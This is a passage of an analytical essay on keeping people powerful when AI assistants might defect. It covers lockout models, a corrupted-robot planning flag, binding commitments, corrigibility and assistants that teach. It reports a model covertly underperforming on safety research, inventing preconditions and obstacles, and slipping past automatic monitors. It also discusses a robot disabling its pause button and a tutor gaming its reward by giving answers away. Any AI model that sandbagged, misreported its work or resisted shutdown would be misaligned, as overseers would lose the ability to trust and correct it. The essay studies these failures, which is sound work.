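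The designer can also limit what the enemy is able or willing to do. A program that manages a calendar can't bolt a door, so the calculation can leave that out. Heitzig and Potham mention a milder fault, in which the robot starts acting at random. Such a robot would sometimes open the bolt again, so a person with keys who waited would get in.

A third limit is how likely the assistant is to turn hostile. Suppose it turns permanently at some point, and the person spends a share h of the discounted future with it in that state. Under the reward from the previous section, which is minus one divided by the number of reachable goals, plan A averages −(1 − h)/16 − h and plan C always gets −1/2. Plan C scores higher once h passes 7/15, or about 47 per cent. With γ = 0.99, h reaches that level if the assistant has about a 0.9 per cent chance of turning at each step.

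Plan B is never better than plan A here, because it also leaves the person with nothing after a defection and gives them fewer rooms before it. The model needs to include both defection and breakdown, since a designer who models only defection may get an assistant that never cuts a key. Keys that a bolt can defeat are useful only if the assistant might also break down.

### The corrupted-robot flag

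The appendix in which Heitzig and Potham suggest a rate of breakdowns also contains a proposal for defection. It works as follows:

1. Add a flag to every state in the robot's world model, which records whether the robot is corrupted. It starts switched off.
2. Give the flag a small chance, δ′, of switching on at each step. Once on, it stays on.
3. While the flag is on, multiply P, the combined power that people have at that moment, by −1. The robot in the model still tries to raise its score, but now it does so by making people powerless.
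4. At the step where the flag switches on, multiply L, the long-term score of everything that follows, by −1. The uncorrupted robot, which is doing the planning, then counts its corrupted successor's gains as losses.

A robot that plans this way expects that it may turn against the person while still having all of its present abilities. It should therefore want to remove some of those abilities, such as its access to the bolt.

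There seems to be no published test of the flag, and working through the formulas turns up a problem. The second change of sign doesn't undo the first. With the exponent for inequality over time set to 1, and a future that is certain, the long-term score is

L = −log₂ [ 2^(−P₁) + γ 2^(−P₂) + … ]

A small P makes a large term, so the moments when people have least power dominate the sum. This is how the original objective protects people from periods of helplessness. Replace each P by −P, change the sign of the result, and the score becomes

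−L = log₂ [ 2^(P₁) + γ 2^(P₂) + … ]

Now a large P makes a large term, so people's best moments dominate. The table ignores discounting and compares two futures after corruption, each with two moments.

| People's power after corruption | Original formula | After both sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits, then 2 bits | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0 bits, then 4 bits | −0.1 | 4.1 |

Under the original formula, the planner prefers the steady 2 bits. With the signs changed, it prefers people to have no power at one moment and a great deal at the next. It would likewise rather leave people with a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits than with 2 bits for certain.

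The corrupted robot in the model is also a milder enemy than it should be. It tries to keep the sum in the second formula small, so given a choice between these two futures, it would leave people with a steady 2 bits. That outcome scores much higher for them under the original formula.

The protection between people remains, because the calculation combines everyone's power into P before changing any sign, and P still depends mostly on the person with the least power.

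The sign changes also distort the scale of the score. L adds up over time instead of averaging, so for a person with a steady 2 bits and γ = 0.99, a long future has L of about 2 − 6.6. The two sign changes turn this into 2 + 6.6, so the planner scores a corrupted future about 13 bits higher than an identical uncorrupted one. In the corridor, a robot that followed the appendix exactly would choose plan A over plan C however high δ′ was.

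The designer can fix this simply by leaving P and L unchanged in every state and reversing only the corrupted robot's choice of action, so that it steers towards low values of L. The planner then evaluates every future with the original formula, and plan C wins once δ′ passes about 0.9 per cent, as before.

The designer also has to decide what the people in the model know. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people's behaviour can depend on the state, which includes the flag. If they react to the flag directly, they stop trusting the robot as soon as it turns. Real people would find out later, from what the robot did, and some might never find out.

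### Promises the assistant can't break

Plan C works because the assistant no longer has the handle. A commitment could have the same effect without anyone handing anything over. Heitzig and Potham (2025) model a commitment by deleting some of the robot's available actions in later states, so the cautious person in the model has to fear only the worst of the actions that remain.

Their example has two buttons and two tasks, called making tea and making coffee here. The robot doesn't know which drink the person wants. It can make one drink straight away. It can commit to making tea if the person presses one button and coffee if they press the other. Or it can wait for the person to press a button, with a private plan for how to respond. The table assumes that ζ = 2 and that a person who knows what the buttons do presses the right one nine times out of ten.

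| What the robot does | Chance of getting tea if they want it | Chance of getting coffee if they want it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes tea straight away | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits, with a private plan for each button | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
| Commits to a drink for each button | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 bits |

In the second row, both buttons look equally bad because the worst outcome of either is the wrong drink, so the person presses one at random. The private plan would have served them well if they had known it, but because they don't, they have less power than if the robot had ignored them and made tea. Committing is better than making tea straight away if the person presses the right button more than about 71 per cent of the time.

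This result doesn't depend on pessimism, because the robot gains by being predictable. Heitzig and Potham point out that a person who expected the robot to take an average action instead of the worst one would see a 50% chance with each button and would still press at random.

The 2026 paper gives a more general proof. Suppose the robot can bind itself at the start to any policy, and a perfectly rational person thinks that anything the robot hasn't ruled out might happen. Then committing to the policy it would have followed anyway never lowers the robot's score, and usually raises it.

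Explaining a whole policy to someone is rarely possible, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a few buttons, each committing it to one policy. The robot looks for the set of policies that best covers the person's possible goals. It can start by picking a random goal for each button and working out the best policy for that goal. It then assigns each remaining goal to the button whose policy serves it best. Next, it works out the best policy for each button's whole group of goals and reassigns the goals, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing.

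All this gives the robot a reason to be clear about its plans, but it protects much less against defection. The person's fear of the robot's worst action affects only what the person does, and the score is still based on the robot's actual policy, under which it never turns. If the person would try their keys whether or not the robot kept the bolt, giving up the bolt doesn't raise the score.

The designer could reward such a sacrifice by combining commitments with worst-case scoring, so that the score uses the worst action still on the list. If the assistant cut three keys and made a binding promise never to close the bolt, the person would have 2 bits in all three situations, which is better than plan C. A promise not to do something also has the advantage that a broken-down robot keeps it automatically.

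#### What could make a promise binding?

Both papers assume that the robot's commitments bind it, and the proof depends on that assumption. In practice, something has to enforce those commitments, and the possible enforcers differ in how well they would work against an assistant that tried to break its commitments.

The simplest method is to give the person the bolt's handle, because the assistant then has no way to break its promise. A separate computer could also work by blocking any command from the assistant to close the bolt, but only if the assistant can't break into the computer or persuade its administrator to change the settings.

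A contract can make the company that runs the assistant pay for breaking a promise. This may deter the company, but it won't deter a thief who has taken control of the assistant. Training an assistant to keep its word is an even weaker defence against it turning on the person, because the danger is that its dispositions will change. A company can also replace a well-trained assistant with a new version that never made the promise.

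A binding promise never to close the bolt also has a drawback, because it prevents the assistant from closing the bolt against a burglar. Plan C avoids this problem because the person holds the handle and can close the bolt themselves.

### Help that shrinks without notice

An assistant can also keep working but do less than it could, without telling anyone. For example, OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research than on comparable work, often without telling the researchers.

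The company tested this with pairs of coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The code in each pair was technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one task read as research on AI safety and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and 16 per cent when it was framed as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed essentially the same share under both framings.

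Open refusals explain only a little of the difference, as the figures in IT之家 show:

| Runs left out of the comparison | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs where the model's recorded reasoning includes a decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also runs where that reasoning includes even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that the model's ethical doubts contributed to the drop, though leaving runs out after the fact can't prove that they caused it. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is too much caution. The gap grew by half when Astra was instructed to be careful. The company found no evidence that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that don't appear in the recorded reasoning.

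*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions to the report. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the model is uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to jailbreak, and that its motive isn't especially malicious. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

Nanda's point matters a great deal to people who rely on an assistant, because silent, partial withdrawal can leave them worse off than a complete breakdown would. The person in the corridor has a key but is used to knocking, and loses time with every knock that goes unanswered. They would use the key if the assistant openly refused to open the door, but they will keep knocking if it pretends the lock is jammed.

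It is also hard to detect. Astra added unnecessary preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's automatic monitors didn't flag most of these sessions as misbehaviour, according to passages thezvi quotes. In everyday use by OpenAI's staff, the model explicitly decided in its reasoning to hold back without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, since most of the gap in the experiment came from runs in which the reasoning contained no such decision.

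Shutdown drills can't reveal this fault, because it occurs only while the assistant is working. Comparing matched tasks can reveal it, and so can having another assistant available. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress with Astra for days, then moved quickly with a different model. A person with no alternative might have concluded that the project was impossible.

The problem may extend beyond one model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's own assessment that Astra's successors were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

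### Making correction the goal

The other way to deal with defection is to build an assistant whose goal is to keep people able to correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making this the AI's only overriding goal. (Ram Potham also co-wrote the two papers on human power.) The AI serves a designated person or group, its *principal*, and tries to increase the principal's ability to understand, guide, change and stop it. It does not resist shutdown, volunteers information about its flaws and asks for advice before doing anything irreversible. It does not try to protect its present goals from change.

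Power here means power over the AI, which is narrower than power in general. Potham and Harms illustrate the difference with dozens of short stories written as training material. In one, an agent learns English so that its principal can correct it in words, which counts as right. In another, an agent thinks its principal is short of food and buys groceries without asking. This counts as wrong, and the agent should at most have suggested a trip to the shop.

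An assistant of this kind would probably not choose plan A, B or C unasked. It would open doors or cut keys, whichever the person requested, and someone who asked it to open doors could come to depend on it as completely as under plan A. Leaving the choice to the person helps only if they foresee the dependence. Arguably, the assistant should warn them, since someone who would lose 4 bits by switching it off is in a poor position to correct it. The proposed tests include a check for gradual disempowerment of the principal.

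The stories differ most clearly from the power objective on shutdown. Heitzig and Potham's robot may disable its pause button if people would lose too much while it was paused. In one of the stories, an agent ordered to shut down notices that it won't be able to help while it is off, but it still shuts down quickly and without protest because obeying such orders is part of being correctable. This difference matters more as people depend more on the assistant.

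But obedience protects only the principal. In another story, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that killing can't be undone and suggests disabling the man instead. When the principal insists, the agent kills the burglar, and the story presents this as correct behaviour. Potham and Harms therefore want audits, legal liability and certification for principals, as well as technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. If those limits are among the AI's own goals, correction is no longer its only goal.

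It also matters who the principal is. If it is the company that runs the assistant, a perfectly corrigible assistant will bolt the door on a customer when the company tells it to, so the customer still needs a handle that opens the door without the assistant.

Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself. An AI that mostly aims to be correctable should help its principal find and fix the ways it isn't, and so become more correctable over time. Their paper proposes training and tests for this idea on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but reports no results.

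The process depends on the AI being open about its flaws, so it could fail with an AI like Astra, whose flaw was a lack of openness. Training may have encouraged that flaw. IT之家 reports that the gap between safety and capabilities work grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one of the automatic graders scored secretly holding back above openly refusing or finishing the work. OpenAI couldn't establish whether that grader was the cause. Potham and Harms also plan to use reinforcement learning with automatic graders, so they would need to check that the graders reward an AI for admitting that it hasn't done the work.

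## Can an assistant be trained to leave people more able without it?

An assistant that turns against someone can lock a door or cancel an electronic key, but it can't easily take back a skill. Teaching is one of the few kinds of help that can last after an assistant stops helping or turns against the person. Engineers have built several machines that try to teach people while helping them, and some of these machines take into account how well the learner performs alone, either in training or in planning. Liu and colleagues call for this kind of design, though their experiments only took away an ordinary chatbot. They describe current AI systems as short-sighted collaborators and want developers to build systems that improve people's long-term competence as well as finish their tasks.

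Each of these machines teaches one kind of task, such as walking, parking or mathematics, and none measures a person's power to achieve many goals.

### How fast should help fade?

Therapists treating stroke patients try to give only as much help as a movement needs. Many rehabilitation robots follow the same rule, called "assist as needed", partly because patients ease off when the robot does the work. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, looks back on 35 years of building such robots and calls this *slacking*, a slow and automatic drop in effort when a movement is going well. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes stroke patients who let a robot do most of the work of lifting their arm. When engineers made the robot reduce its force whenever errors were small, the patients worked harder and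 their accuracy fell only slightly.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how quickly a robot should reduce its help. They simulated an impairment in ten healthy people by having a robot push each person's left leg upwards as they walked on a treadmill. The force was about 6 per cent of the person's body weight and made them step too high. People learned to push back within tens of steps. The robot could also help by cancelling part of its own push.

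The robot chose its helping force R on each step to minimise

½ (error in step height)² + ½ λ R²

where λ sets how much the robot's own force counts as a cost. Leaving aside a term for the impairment itself, the solution is

next force = f × last force + a correction for the last error

The "forgetting factor", f, is 0.4 with the study's figures, so after three accurate steps the robot supplies about 6 per cent of its original force. People's learned effort fades more slowly, with a factor of 0.76, which leaves 44 per cent after three steps. Emken and colleagues argue that the robot has to reduce its force faster than the person reduces their effort, or it will end up doing the job.

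The researchers measured how much people had learned by switching off the push and the help without warning. Someone who has learned to push down then steps too low for a moment, and this after-effect is larger the more they have learned.

| Version of the robot | What happened to the help | Learning, compared with practice without help |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Fell, but not to zero | Slightly less, not significant |
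| Ignores ordinary variation between steps | Fell to zero for everyone | No significant difference |
| Lets go too slowly (f = 0.9) | Ended up cancelling 62 to 117 per cent of the push | Significantly less |

Help also made people's first errors much smaller. The designers changed just one number to make the slow version. The robot was still programmed to reduce its force, but it made people dependent, though only four people tried this version.

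The evidence from patients is weaker. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 randomised trials that compared different amounts or kinds of robotic help. In one, 38 people whose strokes were at least six months earlier did 18 sessions of arm training. Those whose robot assisted as needed gained 4.0 points on a 66-point scale, compared with 2.0 for those who got constant guidance. A trial with 14 people with spinal injuries found no significant difference between assistance as needed and fixed help. In a third trial, seven people who had help in every session improved more than six who had it in only half. Choudhuri and colleagues rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low.

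Patients may gain mainly from their own effort, whether or not a robot helps. In *Robot-assisted reaching exercise promotes arm movement recovery in chronic hemiparetic stroke*, two groups made the same number of reaching movements, one with a robot's help and one without. They improved at about the same rate and still had their gains six months later. This suggests that help does little harm as long as people keep making an effort. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative, and one used an early walking robot that did nothing to prevent slacking.

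### Which mistakes should the assistant allow?

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a machine control a vehicle together. The standard method blends their commands. Suppose the machine has 80 per cent of the control and steers 5 degrees right, while a learner steers 10 degrees left. The car turns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 degrees right. It stays on the road, and the learner may conclude that steering left was correct.

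Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, proposed that assistants should support performance in a way that also lets people learn or keep a skill. Their method, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, compares the total reward expected after the learner's action with the total expected after an expert's. If the difference is below a threshold, the learner's action goes through. If it is above the threshold, the machine may substitute the expert's action, and the larger the difference, the more likely it is to do so. With a threshold of 10 points, a mistake that lowers the expected total by 5 points always goes through, so the learner sees its effect, but the machine usually overrides a mistake that lowers the total by 40. Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task.

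The rule requires good estimates of every action's value. It also treats all minor mistakes alike, although a learner may gain much more from practising some parts of a task than others.

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) presents Z-COACH, a system that uses assistance to decide which sub-skill to coach. A person drives a simulated racetrack with and without help, and Z-COACH measures how much the help improves each sub-skill, such as braking gently. It then coaches the sub-skill that improved most, using controls that make the driver practise it. In a study of 50 people, the coached drivers generally learned smoother lines around the track than people who practised alone for the same time.

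The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Tasks inside that gap should be the best to practise.

### Steering people towards what they can learn

Proximal State Nudging builds this idea into the assistant's moment-to-moment planning. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe an assistant that works as follows:

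1. For each state, it estimates the reward the person would earn from there with help and without it. The difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the state's *learnability*, written φ (phi).
2. It reduces its share of the control from α to α(1 − φ), so people get less help where they have most to learn.
3. It considers several short routes from the present state and gives each a score.
4. It takes the first action of the best route, then plans again.

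The score for a route is

J = w₁ × (average learnability along the route) + w₂ × (task reward)

Srivastava and colleagues weight learnability and task reward equally, at 0.5 each. Suppose an easy route has an average learnability of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, so J is 0.55. A harder route has an average learnability of 0.7 and a task reward of 0.6, so J is 0.65 and the assistant steers towards it. If α is normally 0.8, the machine's share of the control is 0.24 where φ is 0.7 and 0.64 where φ is 0.2. But if the harder route's task reward were only 0.3, its J would be 0.5 and the assistant would choose the easy route.

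A state gets a low φ if the person already does well there alone or does badly even with help. On the racetrack, learnability was highest around a tight turn near the end of the lap. It also depended on speed, so the assistant would nudge a slow driver to take that turn wide and a faster driver to work on the stretch after it.

#### Simulated pilots who can learn

The first test used *Lunar Lander*, the game Du and colleagues used to test their empowerment copilot. Unlike Du's simulated pilots, these pilots were programs that could learn, and they improved over 300 attempts. Srivastava and colleagues regularly measured how well each pilot did with help and alone, and repeated the experiment with ten random starting points.

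Pilots trained with Proximal State Nudging earned more reward and landed more often when they later flew alone than pilots trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, with blended control or with no help. With assistance, they earned about as much reward as pilots using the better alternatives, and they crashed far less during training than pilots who practised alone. The assistant started with only a tenth of the control, because larger shares lowered unaided performance without improving assisted flights.

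#### Sixty people in a driving simulator

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two studies with 30 people each, mostly university students. Each study had three groups of about ten. One group practised with Proximal State Nudging, one with standard blended control and one alone.

In the racing study, everyone drove two laps alone, two practice laps in their group's condition, and two more laps alone. In the parking study, everyone made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, and four more attempts alone. Two of the final four began from an angle that people hadn't seen at the start. The table compares people who practised with Proximal State Nudging with each of the other groups.

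| Measure | Against blended control | Against practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About 5 times larger, significant | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gains in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's lap | Larger, not significant | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions in practice | Low in both groups | Less than half as many, significant |
| Parking: gains in time and collisions, familiar angle | Larger, weak evidence | Larger, weak evidence |
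| Parking: gains, new angle | Up to 7 times larger, strongest evidence | Larger |
| Parking: collisions in practice | More | Less than 60 per cent as many, significant |

The abstract reports gains up to 7 times larger than with blended control and 50 per cent fewer collisions than with practice alone, but these figures come from different comparisons. Drivers who practised alone improved their lap times most, but they also crashed more often. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on lap time and neglected other parts of good driving.

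A ratio such as 7 to 1 can also look impressive because the comparison group hardly improved. With about ten people per group and several measures, the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The result at the new parking angle is more encouraging than its size suggests, because people who had only memorised one manoeuvre would have struggled with it.

Each study took about an hour, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted until the next day. The assistant also used learnability estimates from earlier novices and didn't update them as each person improved. In the parking study, the task reward was constant, so before people parked, the assistant chose where to guide them based only on learnability.

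The method also needs an expert to supply the help. The expert was a controller that followed recordings of skilled drivers for racing, and a mathematical planner for parking. Srivastava and colleagues point out that other forms of shared autonomy need an expert too, but an assistant that helps with all of a person's life would need an expert for every skill it might teach.

### The same gap as a cost and as a guide

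Proximal State Nudging steers people towards states where they do much better with help than without it. For a single goal, learnability is close to C − C₀, the person's chance of success with help minus their chance without it. A penalty on this dependence gap lowers the score in the same states the method steers people towards.

The two uses are compatible if they apply at different times. A large gap today can show where a lesson would help. If the gap is still large next year, that suggests the lesson failed or never happened. A designer could use the gap to choose lessons and unassisted power to judge their results.

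Using J for both jobs would be a mistake. Suppose a bend has φ = 0.7 while a driver is learning it and 0.1 once they have mastered it. The learnability part of J falls by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so J falls unless the task reward rises by more than 0.6. An assistant scored on its total J over many months could therefore do better by keeping the driver a beginner. Proximal State Nudging avoids this because it plans only a short way ahead and treats learnability as fixed while it plans.

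A large gap also doesn't prove that someone can learn. If a robot helps a person lift a one-tonne stone, the gap is as large as it can be, and no amount of practice will close it. Srivastava and colleagues expect the gap to be small when a task is too hard, because the learner fails even with help. That is reasonable for a modest driving aid. But the more an assistant can do, the more often it will help people do things they could never do alone, and the less useful the gap becomes as a guide to teaching.

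### Tutors that have to pass the next test

Language-model tutors raise a similar problem, because an answer can help a student solve today's exercise without teaching them how to solve the next one. An earlier system, TutorRL (2025), rewarded a tutor when a simulated student solved the problem while still able to see the whole conversation. The tutor could earn that reward by giving away the solution, so its designers had to add a penalty for that.

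Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their tutor, EDUARDO, discusses one problem with a simulated student, a language model that makes real mistakes. The student then tries a different problem that needs the same method. It can see what it wrote itself, but the tutor's words are hidden. The tutor's reward starts from the student's gain:

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

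A student who goes from 40 to 55 per cent has a gain of 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. The tutor also gets a penalty if it states something false or hands over the solution.

Macina and colleagues found that testing the student on a new problem was not enough to stop a small version of EDUARDO from giving answers away. Trained without the two penalties, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent with them. Yet the student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 without the penalties and 0.25 with them. The simulated student did about equally well on the new problem whether it had worked out the solution or copied it.

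Human students differ from simulated ones. Bastani and colleagues found that a chatbot that gave human students answers lowered their later test scores, while one that gave hints didn't. A simulated student can therefore fail to show the harm the designer wants to prevent. It also has no lasting memory, so its "learning" consists only of the text it has written in the conversation.

After training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in about 22 per cent of its moves, up from 9 per cent, but it stopped asking them to work independently. Good teachers withdraw support over many problems. Each training conversation covered only one, so any benefit from withdrawing support came too late to be rewarded.

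*AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a related method for training AI students. One language model designs temporary aids for another, the student, during training and tries to improve how the student performs once the aids are gone. According to the paper, an aid can help so much that the student succeeds without learning the task.

No published tutor or coding assistant seems to have been trained on what real people could later do alone. Such training would be slow, because people need time to learn and researchers need time to test them. Researchers already use this measure to evaluate finished systems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in British classrooms with experts supervising its messages. The paper treats students' performance on the next topic as its best test of lasting learning.

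It would be easier to reward an assistant for how well people do with its help, but higher scores with help can go with lower scores without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a game with an AI assistant and later without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). This doesn't show that good assisted play caused poor unaided play, since weaker players may have relied on the AI more. Either way, an assistant trained to raise assisted scores would get misleading feedback about how well it teaches. People who often thought aloud to the AI later did better than people who had never had it, but they chose to work that way, so thinking aloud may not be the cause.

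Designers can also change how people use the model without modifying it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested changes to a chatbot's interface and found that feedback about people's own thinking made them hand less of it to the AI.

### From one skill to many goals

To use these methods in a power objective, a designer would have to turn performance into the chance of reaching a goal. The goal could be "park in this gap within a minute without hitting anything", but not a lap time. If a person succeeds alone in six out of ten attempts, their unaided chance is about 0.6, before any discount for delay.

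The designer would also have to compare lessons across goals. Suppose someone in the corridor can pick the locks of seven rooms, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. Six rooms have the same kind of lock and the seventh has another. One lesson would raise the seventh room's chance to 100 per cent. Another would raise the other six to 70 per cent each. With ζ = 2 and no delay, the person's unassisted power is as follows:

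| Lesson | Sum over goals | Unassisted power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.75 | 1.46 bits |
| The seventh lock | 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5 | 1.81 bits |
| The common lock | 1 + 0.25 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.19 | 2.07 bits |

The second lesson is worth more because the person can use the skill in six places. A tutor that scored each lock separately would choose the first, because a gain of 50 points is larger than one of 20.

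An assistant that plans ahead would need to forecast how practice changes what people can do. Emken and colleagues had such a forecast for a single leg movement, based on a few numbers they had measured in earlier walkers. Proximal State Nudging uses the gap instead. The gap is enough to choose which corner a driver practises next, but not to decide whether an hour of driving lessons is worth more to someone than an hour of being driven.

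The assistant would also need to test regularly how well people do without its help, to find out whether its lessons had worked. In the lander experiment, Srivastava and colleagues ran unaided trials every 30 attempts. With hundreds of goals, the assistant could test only a sample of them.

A gap penalty or a floor on unassisted power could give an assistant a reason to teach, which it could do using methods like these.

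### What can't be taught

People want many things that nobody can do unaided. Nobody can learn to lift a car, make insulin in their own body or read a million pages in an afternoon. If 12 of the 15 rooms in the corridor had doors too heavy for any person, someone who had been taught perfectly could still reach only the corridor and three rooms, or 2 bits. An assistant that opened every door would give them 4 bits, and no teaching could close that 2-bit gap.

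Some people also can't learn what others can. Reinkensmeyer reports that intensive robotic hand training didn't help people with a poor sense of where their fingers are. About half of people who have had a stroke have lost some of this sense. A penalty that pushed the assistant to keep training people who don't benefit would waste their time.

A lasting tool can sometimes help where teaching can't. Reinkensmeyer's laboratory built an arm support that uses springs instead of a robot and holds up the arm without a controller. In the corridor, the assistant could fit the heavy doors with counterweights. Where no such tool exists, the person will still depend on someone or something else.

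Teaching also uses the learner's time. If each of 15 locks took 20 steps to learn, a person would spend 300 steps on lessons, perhaps just to enter a few rooms once. Proximal State Nudging deliberately takes people towards places they find difficult. That suits a student in a simulator but not someone driving to hospital, and on a public road it would also put other people at risk. The person should be able to turn the lessons off.
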